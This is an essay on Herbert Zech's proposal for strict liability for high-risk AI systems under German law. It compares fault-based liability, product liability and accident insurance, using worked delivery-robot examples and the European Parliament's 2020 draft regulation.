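# Herbert Zech's proposal of strict liability for autonomous AI systems

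## What strict liability is in German law, and why Zech wants it for AI

Herbert Zech's proposal would make companies that produce or professionally operate certain high-risk AI systems pay for the harm these systems cause, even when nobody has been careless. A statute would have to define the systems clearly. Zech sees strict liability as a medium-term step. Until then, courts can adapt the existing rules, and in the long run public accident insurance might replace it. Zech is a professor of private law and technology law at Humboldt University in Berlin. He also trained as a biologist, and he wrote about liability for genetic engineering and other new technologies well before he turned to AI.

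The fullest version of Zech's proposal is the expert opinion he wrote for the 73rd German Jurists' Conference (Deutscher Juristentag), a congress at which German lawyers debate law reform. It came out in 2020, and the conference debated it in 2022. *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, a shorter article from the same period, puts the idea rather tentatively, as something to consider once the courts have done what they can. Following one accident through existing German law helps show what the proposal would change.

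### One accident, three rules

Suppose a parcel company sends a delivery robot down a pavement. The robot misjudges a gap, knocks a pedestrian over and breaks her wrist. The company had serviced the robot, installed every update and trained its staff. The manufacturer had tested the robot using the best methods available at the time, and the robot's software has not changed since it left the factory.

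The default rule is fault-based liability under section 823 of the Civil Code. Whoever injures another person's body, health or property pays only if he breached a duty of care. Purely financial losses mostly fall outside the rule unless someone caused them on purpose. Judges work out most of these duties case by case, asking which precautions were possible and reasonable and weighing their cost against their benefit. Zech applied the rule to robots in a chapter of *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (Gless and Seelmann, 2016). He wrote that a company that puts robots among untrained passers-by has to meet an especially high standard of care, but owes nothing if it does. An injured pedestrian then bears her own loss, as part of what German lawyers call the general risk of life.

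She can also seek damages from the manufacturer. Product liability, which rests on EU-wide rules, makes a producer pay for harm caused by a defective product. Under the version Zech was writing about, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may rightly expect. The pedestrian need not show that the producer was negligent, but she must in principle prove the defect, and her injury alone does not prove it. Even if she succeeds, the producer is not liable if the defect was a development risk, meaning a danger that nobody could have recognised with the science and technology available when the product went on the market. Zech therefore counts product liability as liability for a breach of duty, whatever it is called, because the court still examines the producer's care when it decides whether the product was defective.

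Strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*, literally liability for endangerment) applies when a permitted act creates a danger that leads to an injury. In *Gefährdungshaftung und neue Technologien*, Zech (2013) distinguished it from fault-based liability, which applies to conduct the law disapproves of. If a strict liability statute covered delivery robots, the pedestrian would have to show that the robot injured her, and the company's spotless service record would be no defence. No German statute names robots as such, so for now she has no such claim.

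Strict liability applies to permitted activities, so a robot can stay on the pavement while the cost of the harm it causes shifts away from the victim. Judges could shift that cost in a similar way by raising the duties of care until nobody can meet them. But a breach of duty makes the conduct unlawful, and the people it threatens can then go to court to have it stopped. Zech pointed out that impossible duties would therefore amount to a judge-made ban on the activity.

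### The hazard statutes

German law has no general rule of strict liability. Parliament imposes it by statute for one source of danger at a time, and Zech's argument for strict liability for AI relies heavily on the pattern he found in those statutes in 2013.

The older strict liability rules cover railways and energy installations, motor vehicles (section 7 of the Road Traffic Act) and aircraft. In each case, the technology and its dangers, such as trains derailing or cars hitting people, were already familiar when parliament acted. Hardly anyone asked whether the keeper of a car should also be liable for dangers unknown to science.

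For the newer statutes, the main question was whether liability should cover development risks. Parliament passed Section 84 of the Medicines Act in response to thalidomide, the sedative sold in West Germany as Contergan, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Thalidomide's danger was a development risk, so a statute that excused such risks would not have covered the disaster that prompted it. In 1990 parliament added strict liability for genetic engineering and for environmental damage from industrial installations. Zech traces both partly to doubts about whether scientists could be trusted to spot the risks in time. The older and newer statutes overlap somewhat. Parliament designed nuclear liability for known risks, but it also covers unknown ones, as does a rule on water pollution from the late 1950s. Zech quotes the civil lawyer Medicus's remark about the water pollution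 rule that a statute can be cleverer than its legislature.

Product liability exempts producers from this kind of risk, known as a development risk, partly for political reasons. The exemption was a compromise in the European directive of 1985, which allowed member states to depart from it, and when Zech wrote, only Finland and Luxembourg had opted for full liability. He also offers a more principled reason, which is that product liability corrects an imbalance of information between the producer and the buyer, who knows less about the product. With a development risk there is no such imbalance, because nobody knows about the risk. Statutes on dangerous technologies address a different problem, that society as a whole knows too little about the technology.

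The Genetic Engineering Act supports this reading. If someone sells a genetically modified organism as a product, the ordinary product liability rules apply, but the producer cannot use the development-risk defence. The Medicines Act makes the same distinction. A manufacturer is liable for a drug's harmful effects even if they were unforeseeable, but liability for a faulty package leaflet depends on what medical science knew.

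In German doctrine, a "special danger" beyond the general risk of life justifies strict liability for an activity. Harm may be very frequent, as on the roads, or very large, as with nuclear plants. Zech stresses that an activity can also qualify because nobody yet knows how big its risk is, or even whether it is dangerous, and he finds this reasoning behind the genetic engineering rules.

Zech therefore finds that strict liability in Germany covers unknown risks, but only when they come from a source that a statute already names. People injured by a new technology have to rely on fault-based liability until parliament passes a statute that covers it. Courts can respond faster by recognising new duties of care, but they cannot impose a duty to guard against a risk nobody has noticed yet.

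One way to close the gap would be a general clause for all especially dangerous activities, roughly like the American rule on "abnormally dangerous" activities. Zech thought the scope of such a clause too hard to define with certainty. In 2013 he was instead looking for a rule tailored to new technologies as such, possibly modelled on patent law. For AI he has settled on the narrower and more conventional option of adding another named source of danger to the list.

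### How far the car parallel goes

Cars are the obvious precedent, and self-driving cars are the one kind of robot already largely outside the gap. Under section 7, the keeper of a car (roughly, the person who runs it and is responsible for it) must pay for the harm its operation causes, except in cases of force majeure. Christian Armbrüster, a law professor at the Free University of Berlin, explains in Gless and Seelmann's volume that this operating danger includes technical defects as well as driver error. The keeper therefore remains liable when software replaces the driver.

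In his own chapter there, Zech concluded that there were good reasons to treat robots like cars. The law allows cars, a useful but dangerous technology, on condition of official approval, attaches strict liability to their use and requires insurance to cover that liability. He also saw that this model is better at spreading losses over everyone who uses the technology, which can make its introduction possible, than at making the technology safer. A keeper can maintain his car and drive it less, and may get a lower insurance premium for doing so, but he cannot redesign the brakes. This hardly matters for cars because the technology is mature. Robots were far from mature, so a rule aimed only at their users would put no direct pressure on the people able to improve them. Zech thought demand for safe robots might supply some of that pressure.

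He rejected a comparison with animals on similar grounds. The keeper of a pet is strictly liable for it under section 833 of the Civil Code, and pets, like autonomous machines, can behave unpredictably. But a pet's keeper is the person best able to control it. Someone who buys a household robot makes hardly any relevant decision except to use it, and only the manufacturer can shape and limit what it does. *Liability for AI* (Zech, 2021) makes it a general requirement that liability rules take account of who can actually exercise control. This requirement also explains why his later proposal includes producers alongside professional operators.

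### What is new about the technology

Zech treats AI systems as tools, a premise that some legal scholars dispute. He grants that they are increasingly complex and powerful, but argues that the law can still judge how people use them without treating the machines as actors. In 2016 he had also given practical reasons for this view. The law does not treat even animals that show self-awareness as persons. A separate legal entity could be set up to answer for each robot's debts, but it would need capital and a human representative, which would be a heavy burden for a household with a cleaning robot.

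If the systems are only tools, something else has to explain why the old rules no longer suffice. Zech points to three technical developments.

The first is learning ability. A programmer no longer has to think through every state a system might enter, because the system changes its behaviour in response to data from outside. This is useful but also risky, since the system may do things nobody foresaw, and some of the programmer's influence passes to whoever trains it. Zech (2020), in *Risiken digitaler Systeme*, a longer version of the technical chapter of the conference opinion, distinguishes between being unable to predict the system's behaviour and being unable to explain it afterwards. For an injured person, the second can be as bad as the first, because a breach of duty is hard to prove if nobody can say why the machine did what it did.

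Zech uses "robotics" to mean connecting digital systems to sensors and moving parts. A conventional computer gives its output to a person, who then decides what to do. A robot acts on the output itself, so a software error can injure someone without any human decision in between. Zech mentions an earlier example, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty control system injured patients in the 1980s. That case remained mostly a matter for specialists, but robots in streets and homes expose the general public to this risk.

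Connectivity adds another risk. Machines increasingly act on data from other machines, so wrong data from one can cause an accident involving another, and attackers can use the connections to get in. Connectivity also makes the cause of an accident harder to prove. The victim can usually identify the machine that hit her, and through it the manufacturer and operator, but perhaps not the distant supplier of the bad data. Zech also says that a car can drive itself only if it is networked with many others. That looks overstated, since driverless taxis now in service steer mainly by their own sensors, but the problem of proof does not depend on this claim.

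In his 2016 chapter in Gless and Seelmann, Zech sorted the dangers of these developments into two groups, one of which is harder for the law to handle than the other. The first, automation risk, comes from machines that carry out a task without human help but follow fixed rules. They can fail because their software is complex, and they become more dangerous when they are mobile, powerful or networked. Still, their behaviour in normal operation is predictable, and engineers have known about software faults for decades. Selling and using such machines is normally compatible with due care, especially if they cause fewer accidents than people do.

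Autonomy risk arises when a machine changes the rules behind its own behaviour. Zech allows for degrees. A satnav that picks a new route after a traffic report is already autonomous in a weak sense, although the method by which it calculates routes stays the same. A machine that rewrites the method is unpredictable in principle. (Many of today's systems fit neither group neatly. Engineers train them and then freeze them before release, so they rewrite nothing on the street, yet no programmer ever wrote their rules out. "Learning ability" describes them better than the 2016 definition of autonomy does.)

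In 2016 Zech took a strict view of robots that, unlike the one in the pavement accident, keep learning after delivery. Because so little was known about the size of the risk, he thought that selling such a robot for use in open public space, or using it there, was generally a breach of duty in itself. He also saw good reasons to treat the autonomy itself as a design defect. Manufacturers could not plead development risk, because the danger was obvious from the start and only the particular accident was unforeseeable. He made exceptions for enclosed sites, expert supervision and properly secured trials, and suggested that for a transitional period manufacturers should release new behaviour only through updates that people had checked.

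On this view, a pedestrian hit by a learning robot would be better off under existing law than one hit by a fixed-program robot, because she could point to a breach of duty. She has this advantage only while the law treats learning robots as too risky for the street. If parliament decides that their benefits justify allowing them there, selling and using them becomes lawful, and she loses her claim for breach of duty. Zech would then introduce strict liability as the counterpart of the permission.

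## Why strict liability and not fault

Some learning robots allowed on the street will injure people even though nobody was careless. Fault-based liability leaves the loss with the injured person. Zech wants to move it to the firm, mainly for economic reasons. In his German article on AI, he writes that liability law should aim at the level of risk at which a technology's benefits exceed its harm by the widest margin, rather than at preventing all harm. He thinks fault-based liability misses that level when the technology is new.

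### What judges can know

Fault-based liability requires judges to weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit, so they need to know a good deal about the risk. Zech doubts that they know enough while engineers are still developing the technology. The people building a system usually know more about its dangers than judges, legislators or public authorities do. If the court sets the standard of care too low, developers have no reason to exceed it.

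Judges also rule after the accident, knowing what went wrong, so they tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand. This error makes liability too harsh, which is somewhat at odds with the worry about low standards. Zech mainly objects to the uncertainty, since a firm learns only in court which precautions it should have taken. He also opposes letting courts avoid the problem by setting impossibly high duties of care, because judges would then be making a choice that belongs to parliament, and firms would have no settled case law to plan by.

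The argument that courts know too little to set the right level of care is stronger for new technologies than for mature ones, because courts learn over time. Zech granted in 2013 that a manufacturer's duty to monitor its products after sale becomes effective once the first injuries come to light. Strict liability also requires the state to know something about the risks, because parliament has to decide which systems are dangerous enough to cover. That is easier than determining the right level of care for each system, but parliament can still get it wrong.

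### Victims who cannot get out of the way

Fault-based liability usefully gives potential victims a reason to protect themselves, because they bear the loss whenever the firm was careful. But passers-by know nothing about a new robot's weaknesses, and if robots are everywhere, people cannot avoid them. In those circumstances, fault-based liability promotes the technology at the victims' expense, as Zech thinks it may have done in the early industrial period.

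Zech mentions in a footnote that regulators could let people opt out, for example by making firms offer a version that does not learn or a switch that turns the learning off. That would help the owner of a household robot but do little for a pedestrian, who cannot choose which robots she encounters.

Victims could also insure themselves, but Zech objected in 2013 that the injurer would then lose the incentive to avoid harm. The pedestrian's insurance would pay her hospital bill, but the parcel company would have no more reason than before to avoid hitting her.

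### A robot that should stay in the depot

Strict liability affects how much of an activity people do (the activity level) as well as how carefully they do it (the level of care). Some invented figures for the parcel company's robot illustrate the difference.

The robot earns the company €50 a day and causes an average of €100 a day in harm to passers-by. A sensor costing €20 a day cuts the harm to €40. Courts require the sensor because it prevents three times as much harm as it costs. Another device, costing €5 a day, would cut the harm further, to €15, but no court knows about it and the company's engineers haven't found it yet. In the table, the result for society is the robot's earnings minus the cost of precautions and the remaining harm.

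| Equipment | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Company's result under fault | Company's result under strict liability | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €100 | −€50 | −€50 | −€50 |
| Sensor | €20 | €40 | +€30 | −€10 | −€10 |
| Sensor and device | €25 | €15 | +€25 | +€10 | +€10 |

Under fault-based liability, the company fits the sensor, owes nothing and keeps €30 a day. Passers-by bear €40 of harm a day, so society would be €10 a day better off without the robot. The company has no reason to stop using it, or to look for the device, which would cost the company €5 a day and benefit only other people.

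Under strict liability, the company would lose €10 a day with the sensor alone, so it would leave the robot in the depot. Once its engineers find the device, the company and society both gain €10 a day. The last two columns match because the company now bears the whole cost of the harm, an effect economists call internalisation.

If judges knew about the device, they would require it, and society would gain the same €10 under fault-based liability. But as long as only the sensor exists, even a perfectly informed court has trouble stopping the loss, because the company is already running its robot as carefully as anyone can. The court could only rule that using the robot at all is careless, and it cannot do so once parliament has permitted the activity.

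Under strict liability, the company estimates the risk itself, using whatever it knows, so no court or regulator has to. Zech calls this the "tapping of private risk information", a phrase he takes from Gerhard Wagner, a German specialist in liability law. The reasoning does not extend to consumers, who have no special information about the risk.

It also depends on the company being able to pay. The €100 of expected daily harm might come from a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of a €100,000 accident. A company with assets of only €10,000 would then have an expected liability of just €10 a day, and would make more money running the robot without even the sensor. Zech recognises that firms might deliberately hold too little capital, and would have the law require insurance or some other security.

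### Paying for safer designs

The device in the example also shows why Zech expects strict liability to make technology safer over time. A strictly liable firm saves a euro in damages for every euro of harm that a safer design prevents, while a firm liable only for fault saves nothing from that design once it has met its duties of care.

Zech quotes a sharper version of this point that Wagner made in 1991. If firms could escape liability because a danger was unknowable, the law would practically punish research into hidden dangers, since a firm that discovered one would have to do something about it and could no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

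Strict liability gives the company operating a robot an incentive to make it safer, but that company often cannot change the design. Zech replies that contracts pass the incentive on to those who can, since firms can agree among themselves who pays for the risk. That seems plausible for a parcel company that buys hundreds of robots and employs engineers to inspect them, but a small firm that cannot tell a safe robot from a dangerous one has much less bargaining power.

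### Risks nobody can see

The company in the example knew its expected harm to the euro, but nobody knows the expected harm from a development risk. Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott, who wrote a standard German textbook on the economics of private law, object that a risk nobody can recognise cannot influence anybody's decisions, so making people liable for it achieves nothing. This is a serious problem for Zech's argument about private knowledge, because if nobody knows about the danger, the firm has no information for liability to draw on.

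Zech replies that some risks fall between known and unknown. A firm launching a new technology can see that it is new and that few people have studied its dangers. He cites the Austrian lawyer Helmut Koziol, who thought liability defensible if one can at least recognise that the risks are unrecognisable. Zech concedes that such a firm cannot work out the ideal scale of its activity, but it can wait until researchers know more or pay for the research itself. If it goes ahead anyway, he expects it to take the greatest possible care. Waiting may also mean giving up little. Zech quotes the American judge and legal economist Richard Posner, who observed that a new activity usually has good substitutes.

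In an older edition that Zech quotes at length, Schäfer and Ott accept that liability for unforeseeable harm can lead a firm to spend money on finding out whether a seemingly harmless activity is dangerous. But they doubt that the person who causes the harm is usually the right one to do this research. Their example is the operator of a public building contaminated with asbestos, a material long thought harmless. Zech answers that this doubt does not apply if the person could at least suspect a risk.

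So the dispute is partly about who could have suspected a risk, and on this point AI supports Zech's argument. The operator of the asbestos building had no reason to suspect one and no laboratory. A company developing a learning robot knows from the start that the machine may do things nobody predicted, and it has the engineers and data to investigate.

Faure, Visscher and Weber are more sceptical about what liability can achieve. In *Liability for Unknown Risks* (2016), they conclude that it remains inherently difficult to use tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) to encourage people to generate information about unknown risks. They see strong arguments for safety regulation that works alongside liability.

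Zech's reply is strongest for decisions about scale and research. A vague suspicion is reason enough to start with ten robots in one district instead of a thousand across the city, and to test them for longer. Such a suspicion is much less useful for choosing precautions. Suppose the company thinks the unknown part of the harm could be €5 or €500 a day. Strict liability gives it a reason to take that harm into account but doesn't help it tell which figure is right, and "the greatest possible care" may be far more care than the risk justifies. A regulator that collects accident reports from many firms could well know more than any one of them, which supports the mixture that Faure and colleagues recommend.

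### Acceptance and deterrence

Zech also expects the public to accept a new technology more readily if the people who profit from it pay for the harm it causes. This is the weakest of his premises, because he writes only that acceptance "might be increased" and offers no surveys or other evidence. Any reliable source of compensation might reassure people just as well, and Zech himself expects accident insurance to produce a high level of acceptance. In 2013 he objected to having the state pay because firms would lose their incentive to prevent harm. That is a good objection, but it relies on the incentive argument and doesn't support the one about acceptance.

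CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, argued that the existing rules already protect people well and warned the European Commission that overly broad liability rules could hamper the development and use of AI in the EU. Zech regards this deterrent effect as the most important argument against strict liability.

Zech answers that strict liability forbids nothing and lets firms judge for themselves whether a technology is worth its risks. A regulator who knows too little to make that judgement might have to impose a ban as a precaution, and even a permit system requires some knowledge of the risk. Zech therefore considers liability the less restrictive choice, and adopts another German lawyer's description of it as a "freedom-emphasising uncertainty rule". He adds that the statute should clearly define the conditions for liability and cap the amounts payable, so that firms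 can calculate their potential liability.

Strict liability doesn't forbid any use of robots, but it can still deter many uses, as it did with the robot that stayed in the depot. That was no loss, because the robot did more harm than good. Deterrence is an objection to strict liability only where it keeps out robots that do more good than harm.

That can happen when other people share the benefits without paying for them. Suppose the robot also reduces delivery traffic, and local residents value the quieter streets at €15 a day. With the sensor alone, the robot is now worth €5 a day to society. Under strict liability, the company still loses €10 a day and leaves the robot in the depot, whereas under fault-based liability it would have sent it out. Strict liability makes the company bear all of the harm, but the company collects only part of the benefit. The same problem arises when the robot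 prevents accidents. If it replaces a bicycle courier who occasionally knocks somebody over despite being careful, the company earns nothing from preventing those injuries.

The comparison with a ban is also too favourable to Zech's side, because legislators have other choices. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, allows high-risk systems onto the market on conditions such as risk management and documentation. Strict liability still has supporters. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommends it for high-risk systems to keep national rules from diverging. Industry might see some merit in that, since differing national rules can also deter firms.

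### The parallel with patents

Critics of liability for development risks had argued that if competitors copy an invention, the firm that developed it may be left with the liability and little of the gain, and so may decide not to innovate at all. Zech had already considered this argument in 2013. He called it legitimate but thought it overlooked patents.

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to exploit an invention for up to 20 years, but the law has no equally general rule about who bears the risks of a new technology. Zech wanted the gains and the risks to go together, on the principle that whoever profits from a dangerous activity should also pay for the harm it causes.

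Patent law also helped him with a drafting problem. A statute cannot name dangers that nobody has discovered yet, but patent offices routinely decide whether an invention is new by checking whether the public already had access to it. Zech used the same test in a draft rule of three short paragraphs:

- If a new technology injures someone's life, body or property, its "economic user" must pay for the damage.
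- This liability ends 20 years after the technology first became known to the public.
- "Technology" means any instruction for bringing about a causally foreseeable result.

The 20-year period matches the maximum term of a patent, but the rule would apply whether or not anyone held a patent. Otherwise, an invention that could not be patented on moral grounds would escape liability. The period would start only when the invention became public, which would give firms a reason to publish.

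An economic user is a firm that uses the technology commercially or licenses it to others. Someone who only develops it would not be liable, since Zech did not want to impose liability for doing science. He exempted consumers because they gain little from the invention and have little influence over its risks. Existing law makes similar distinctions. Private, non-commercial use does not infringe a patent, and the Genetic Engineering Act holds the firm that sells modified seed liable, but not the farmer who sows it.

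Zech tested the rule on nanotechnology, carbon capture and storage, and the electronic cigarette. The electronic cigarette shows the rule's main weakness. Its patent application became public in early 2006, so liability would have ended in early 2026, though some illnesses that vaping might cause could appear years later. For the sake of legal certainty, Zech accepted that the rule would not cover long-term harm, and he did not ease the victim's burden of proving causation. This is a serious drawback in a rule meant for unknown risks, because a danger that takes decades to appear is especially likely to stay unknown.

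The parallel with patent law does not solve the problem of the quieter streets either. A patent protects a firm against imitators, but Zech notes that it does not protect against rivals who find a different solution. It also does not let the firm charge residents who never ordered a parcel. Zech returned to the point in 2021 and wrote that anyone in full control of a risk will almost always benefit from the activity at least indirectly, and that patent law helps to ensure this. But a firm that pays for all of the harm and collects only some of the benefit will still hold back some useful machines. A subsidy would address that more directly than a patent.

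For AI, Zech has kept the principle that gains and risks belong together, and he suggests applying it to data suppliers as well. He has not carried over the 20-year rule. Its definition of technology would have fit poorly because it depends on a foreseeable result, and his main concern about learning systems is that they do things nobody foresaw.

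## Who would pay, up to what limit, and with what insurance

Liability changes behaviour only if it falls on someone who can behave differently. Zech therefore wants to place it on whoever controls the risk. In his account, a person controls a risk if they cause it, know about it and can change it, either by taking more care or by doing less of the activity.

Automation moves control from users to producers. Someone in a self-driving car is a passenger who can only decide whether to get in, and Zech adds that even this choice gets harder as digital systems spread through everyday life. He would therefore place strict liability for high-risk systems mainly on producers. Operators would also be liable if they have special expertise, meaning that running digital systems is their main business. Consumers would not be liable, because they control too little.

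In his 2016 chapter for Gless and Seelmann, Zech still leaned towards making operators pay, as with cars. He worried that robots were so new that producers might be unable to calculate their liability and might therefore keep useful machines off the market. That worry still applies to his later proposal, which relies on a cap to make the liability calculable.

### The European Parliament's draft

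The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) focused on the liability of operators. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose a regulation and included a complete draft. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, but the draft never became law.

The Parliament compared the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car, and expected the operator to be the first person a victim could find. A frontend operator benefits from the system's operation and has some control over its risk, like the parcel company with its robot. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, like a company that updates the robot's software remotely. A victim could have claimed the full amount from either. Whoever paid could then have recovered part of it from the other,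 in proportion to the control each had.

Christiane Wendehorst devised the distinction between the two kinds of operator for an expert group advising the Commission. Her *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the draft would have required operators of high-risk systems to buy insurance and allowed them only one defence, force majeure. The draft presumed that operators of all other AI systems were at fault unless they showed otherwise. Wendehorst objected that this presumption would burden even a consumer with a smart lawnmower.

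The Parliament's draft was meant to list every high-risk system in an annex, which the Commission would review at least every six months, but the Parliament left the annex blank. According to Wendehorst, an earlier list had met heavy resistance because it was inconsistent. Zech's proposal could face the same difficulty, because it depends on a statute that clearly defines the covered systems. He says the classification should consider both the technology and the sector that uses it, but his articles don't contain a list either.

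Zech's main concern was a clause about producers, which he thought could be read in two ways. A producer who keeps updating its robots looks like a typical backend operator, but the draft covered backend operators only if their liability was "not already covered" by the 1985 product liability directive.

Suppose a robot injures a pedestrian and she cannot prove a defect. On a general reading, the producer is not strictly liable, even though her product liability claim fails, because the directive covers producers as a group. On a concrete reading, the producer would be strictly liable because product liability does not cover this particular injury. Zech (2022), in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, found that the draft had not conclusively settled the responsibility of manufacturers.

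The general reading would reverse the risk control rule, because the parcel company would pay for every accident while the firm that can redesign the robot would pay only for proven defects. Zech would avoid this by writing strict liability for producers of high-risk systems directly into the product liability rules.

### Four test cases

A company that operates a commercial fleet of delivery robots decides how many to send out, where they go and how often to service them. The company and the producer would both be strictly liable. Zech does not specify in his articles how they should divide the liability, though the European Parliament's rule of dividing it by degree of control would suit his principle.

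The parcel company is a harder case because its main business is delivering parcels, and it may own ten robots and two hundred vans. Under Zech's narrower wording it would not be strictly liable, although elsewhere in the article he refers more broadly to "commercial actors". A main-business test would also produce odd results, since a hospital group could run hundreds of robots without strict liability, while a start-up whose main business is running five robots would be strictly liable. The operator's knowledge of the risk would be a better criterion, but it is harder to write into a statute.

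Suppose an owner teaches her household robot to carry laundry down a shared staircase, where it trips a neighbour. Zech accepts that an operator who trains a learning system has more control over it than one who runs a conventional system. The owner helped cause the risk and could have changed it, but she probably knows little about how the robot will apply what it learned. The consumer exemption would protect her, and the producer would pay. This is defensible because the producer can limit what the robot is able to learn.

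The neighbour could still sue the owner for carelessness, though in 2016 Zech expected courts to demand little of consumers beyond tasks like installing updates. He does not discuss an owner who deliberately teaches a robot something dangerous. Such an owner would be liable for fault, but it is unclear whether the producer would also have to pay.

If an outside supplier's map marks a flight of steps as a ramp and a robot falls down the steps onto someone, the victim can claim from the producer and the fleet company. They can then try to recover the money from the supplier under their contracts. Zech leaves open whether the victim should also have a strict liability claim against the supplier. His principle supports such a claim, since the supplier helped cause the accident and could have checked its data. But he also writes that the law may need to clarify or even limit data suppliers' liability,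 and he calls for a thorough study. One reason for caution is that a single map may guide a million machines, and its supplier cannot know how each will use it.

The Parliament's draft would not have settled this case either. Under its definition, a backend operator had to define the technology's features and provide support as well as data, so a company that only sells data would probably not have qualified.

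In his articles on AI, Zech deals mainly with injuries and property damage, and does not say whether strict liability should extend to purely financial loss. Such a loss could occur if a company's purchasing software placed thousands of orders by mistake and drove up the price for other buyers. German law has a precedent for covering it, which Zech mentioned in a footnote in 2013. Strict liability for water pollution does not require an injury to a protected right such as health or property.

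Wendehorst shows why legislators should be wary of extending strict liability to financial loss. The European Parliament's draft covered significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. If recruitment software had been on the high-risk list, an employer whose software advised against a candidate would have owed the candidate compensation for the lost job, even if the advice was sound. Business decisions cost other people money all the time, so liability for financial loss needs a further condition. One option Wendehorst considers is to limit it to prohibited AI practices, but that would no longer be strict liability in Zech's sense.

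### What a cap does

Insurers find it hard to price a loss that could be any size. In 2013 Zech acknowledged the objection that development risks are hardly insurable, and answered that a statute could cap liability, as other strict liability statutes do.

Section 12 of the Road Traffic Act limits strict liability for cars to €5 million per accident for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage. Both limits double if the harm results from an automated or autonomous driving function. Section 33 of the Genetic Engineering Act sets a limit of €85 million. Zech suggests no figure for AI in his articles.

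The liability limits for cars apply only to claims under the Road Traffic Act. A victim who can prove that the driver or keeper was careless can claim the rest of her loss under the ordinary fault rule, which has no cap.

A cap on liability also weakens internalisation. Even with the sensor fitted, the parcel company's robot causes an average of €40 of harm a day. Suppose this comes from one €400,000 accident in every 10,000 robot-days.

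| | No cap | Cap of €250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's earnings per day | €50 | €50 |
| Cost of the sensor | €20 | €20 |
| Company's expected liability | €40 | €25 |
| Company's result | −€10 | +€5 |
| Result for society | −€10 | −€10 |

The liability cap leads the company to use a robot it would otherwise leave in the depot. The company makes €5 a day while society loses €10. If there is an accident, the victim is left €150,000 short unless she can prove fault.

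The cap also affects which precautions save the company money. A padded bumper that reduced the damage from €400,000 to €250,000 would prevent €15 of harm a day, but the company would save nothing by fitting one because it would pay €250,000 either way.

A cap as high as the one for automated cars would make no difference to this robot, whose accidents cost far less than €10 million. High caps matter only in disasters. But Zech argues for strict liability partly because nobody yet knows how large some of the dangers are, and the prospect of paying for a disaster gives a firm a strong reason to hold back. A cap weakens that reason to make the risk insurable. Zech accepts this trade-off but gives no method for setting the cap.

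### Making sure the money is there

Strict liability does little to restrain a company that lacks the capital to compensate its victims. Zech calls the use of such companies a "looting strategy". The remedy he proposes depends on the kind of risk.

Zech suggests compulsory liability insurance mainly for small, frequent accidents, such as those on the roads. Insurers can learn from many past claims of this kind. As an alternative, he mentions proof of funds, which the statutes on environmental damage and genetic engineering provide for. A company has to show in advance that it could pay, for instance with an insurance policy or a bank guarantee. This seems better suited to rare and very large losses, though Zech does not say so outright.

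In 2016 Zech pointed out that insurance premiums can preserve a firm's incentive to avoid accidents. This requires insurers to charge less for safer robots, because if the premium were the same for every robot, the firm would gain nothing by fitting a safer device.

By 2021 Zech doubted that compulsory insurance for the owners or operators of IT systems would be practical, because there may be so many systems. Wendehorst makes the point with robot vacuum cleaners, which rarely cause serious injuries on their own. Millions of businesses would have to insure them, and she thinks only the insurance industry would benefit. She would rather apply strict liability to large cleaning or mowing robots in public spaces.

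Putting producers first makes the number of insurance policies more manageable, since one manufacturer's policy could cover a million vacuum cleaners. But Zech also fears that if only the machine directly involved in an accident can be identified, its insurance will become expensive while more distant contributors pay nothing.

### When nobody can prove the cause

Strict liability spares victims from proving fault, but they still have to prove what caused the harm. Wendehorst gives the example of a smart watering system that floods a property. The system may be unsafe, but the flood may also be due to a humidity sensor bought separately or to another company's weather data. Wendehorst thinks strict liability would help because the water clearly came from the system's pipes, so whoever is liable for the system would have to pay.

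Zech worries about the incentives this would create. If the producer of the watering system always pays instead of the weather service, the weather service has less reason to check its data. The producer could try to recover the money from the weather service, but would face the same problem of proof.

The law can help victims by presuming causation for certain high-risk activities, or by requiring firms to keep records of what their systems did. But a presumption can only apply to a particular system. If dozens of connected machines contributed to an accident and nobody can single one out, the victims bear the loss and firms have little reason to be careful.

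For such cases, Zech suggests replacing liability with accident insurance modelled on Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work. That scheme compensates injured employees out of employers' contributions, whether or not the employer was careless. An AI scheme would cover everyone, and an injured person would have to show only that a listed kind of high-risk system was an essential condition of her injury. Producers and professional operators would pay the contributions, and in return victims could no longer sue them.

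The main objection to accident insurance is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. In 2016 Zech thought accident insurance inferior to strict liability for this reason, though he already saw ways to preserve some incentive to take care. By 2020 he was more confident that the scheme could be designed to work. Firms would pay contributions according to risk class, with surcharges for certain kinds of misconduct. The insurer could also reclaim from careless firms what it had paid to victims. It would have to prove the breach of duty, but it would be much better equipped to do so than a victim.

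Recourse against careless firms is the weakest part of this design. The scheme is meant for accidents whose cause nobody can trace, so the insurer will often be unable to identify the careless firm. The work-accident provision that Zech cites as a model also allows recourse only for intent or gross negligence. If parliament copied it, a firm that was ordinarily careless would at most pay a higher contribution.

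The effects would therefore depend on how the insurer set the contributions. If it charged the parcel company €40 a day for each robot, the robot with only a sensor would stay in the depot, just as under uncapped strict liability. But the company would have no reason to fit a better device unless doing so put the robot in a class with lower contributions. To set such classes, the insurer would have to know which designs are safer, and Zech doubts that public bodies know this while a technology is new. But he expects the insurer to learn this over time and share its knowledge with the public, so accident insurance should work better once the insurer has data from enough accidents.

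Wendehorst considers such schemes realistic for particular fields, such as connected driving, but not for AI as a whole. Zech partly answers this objection by limiting his scheme to a list of high-risk systems.

Zech puts accident insurance last in his timetable, after courts have adapted duties of care and rules of proof and parliament has considered strict liability. Accident insurance would come up for debate once people can no longer avoid digital systems in daily life.

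Zech gives no dates for these stages and does not say what should trigger the move from one to the next. A sensible test would be whether victims can still identify which machine caused the harm, and the answer will differ between technologies. Cars that steer by one another's data might need accident insurance while strict liability still works well for a delivery robot that relies on its own sensors.

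## Whether reformed product liability is enough

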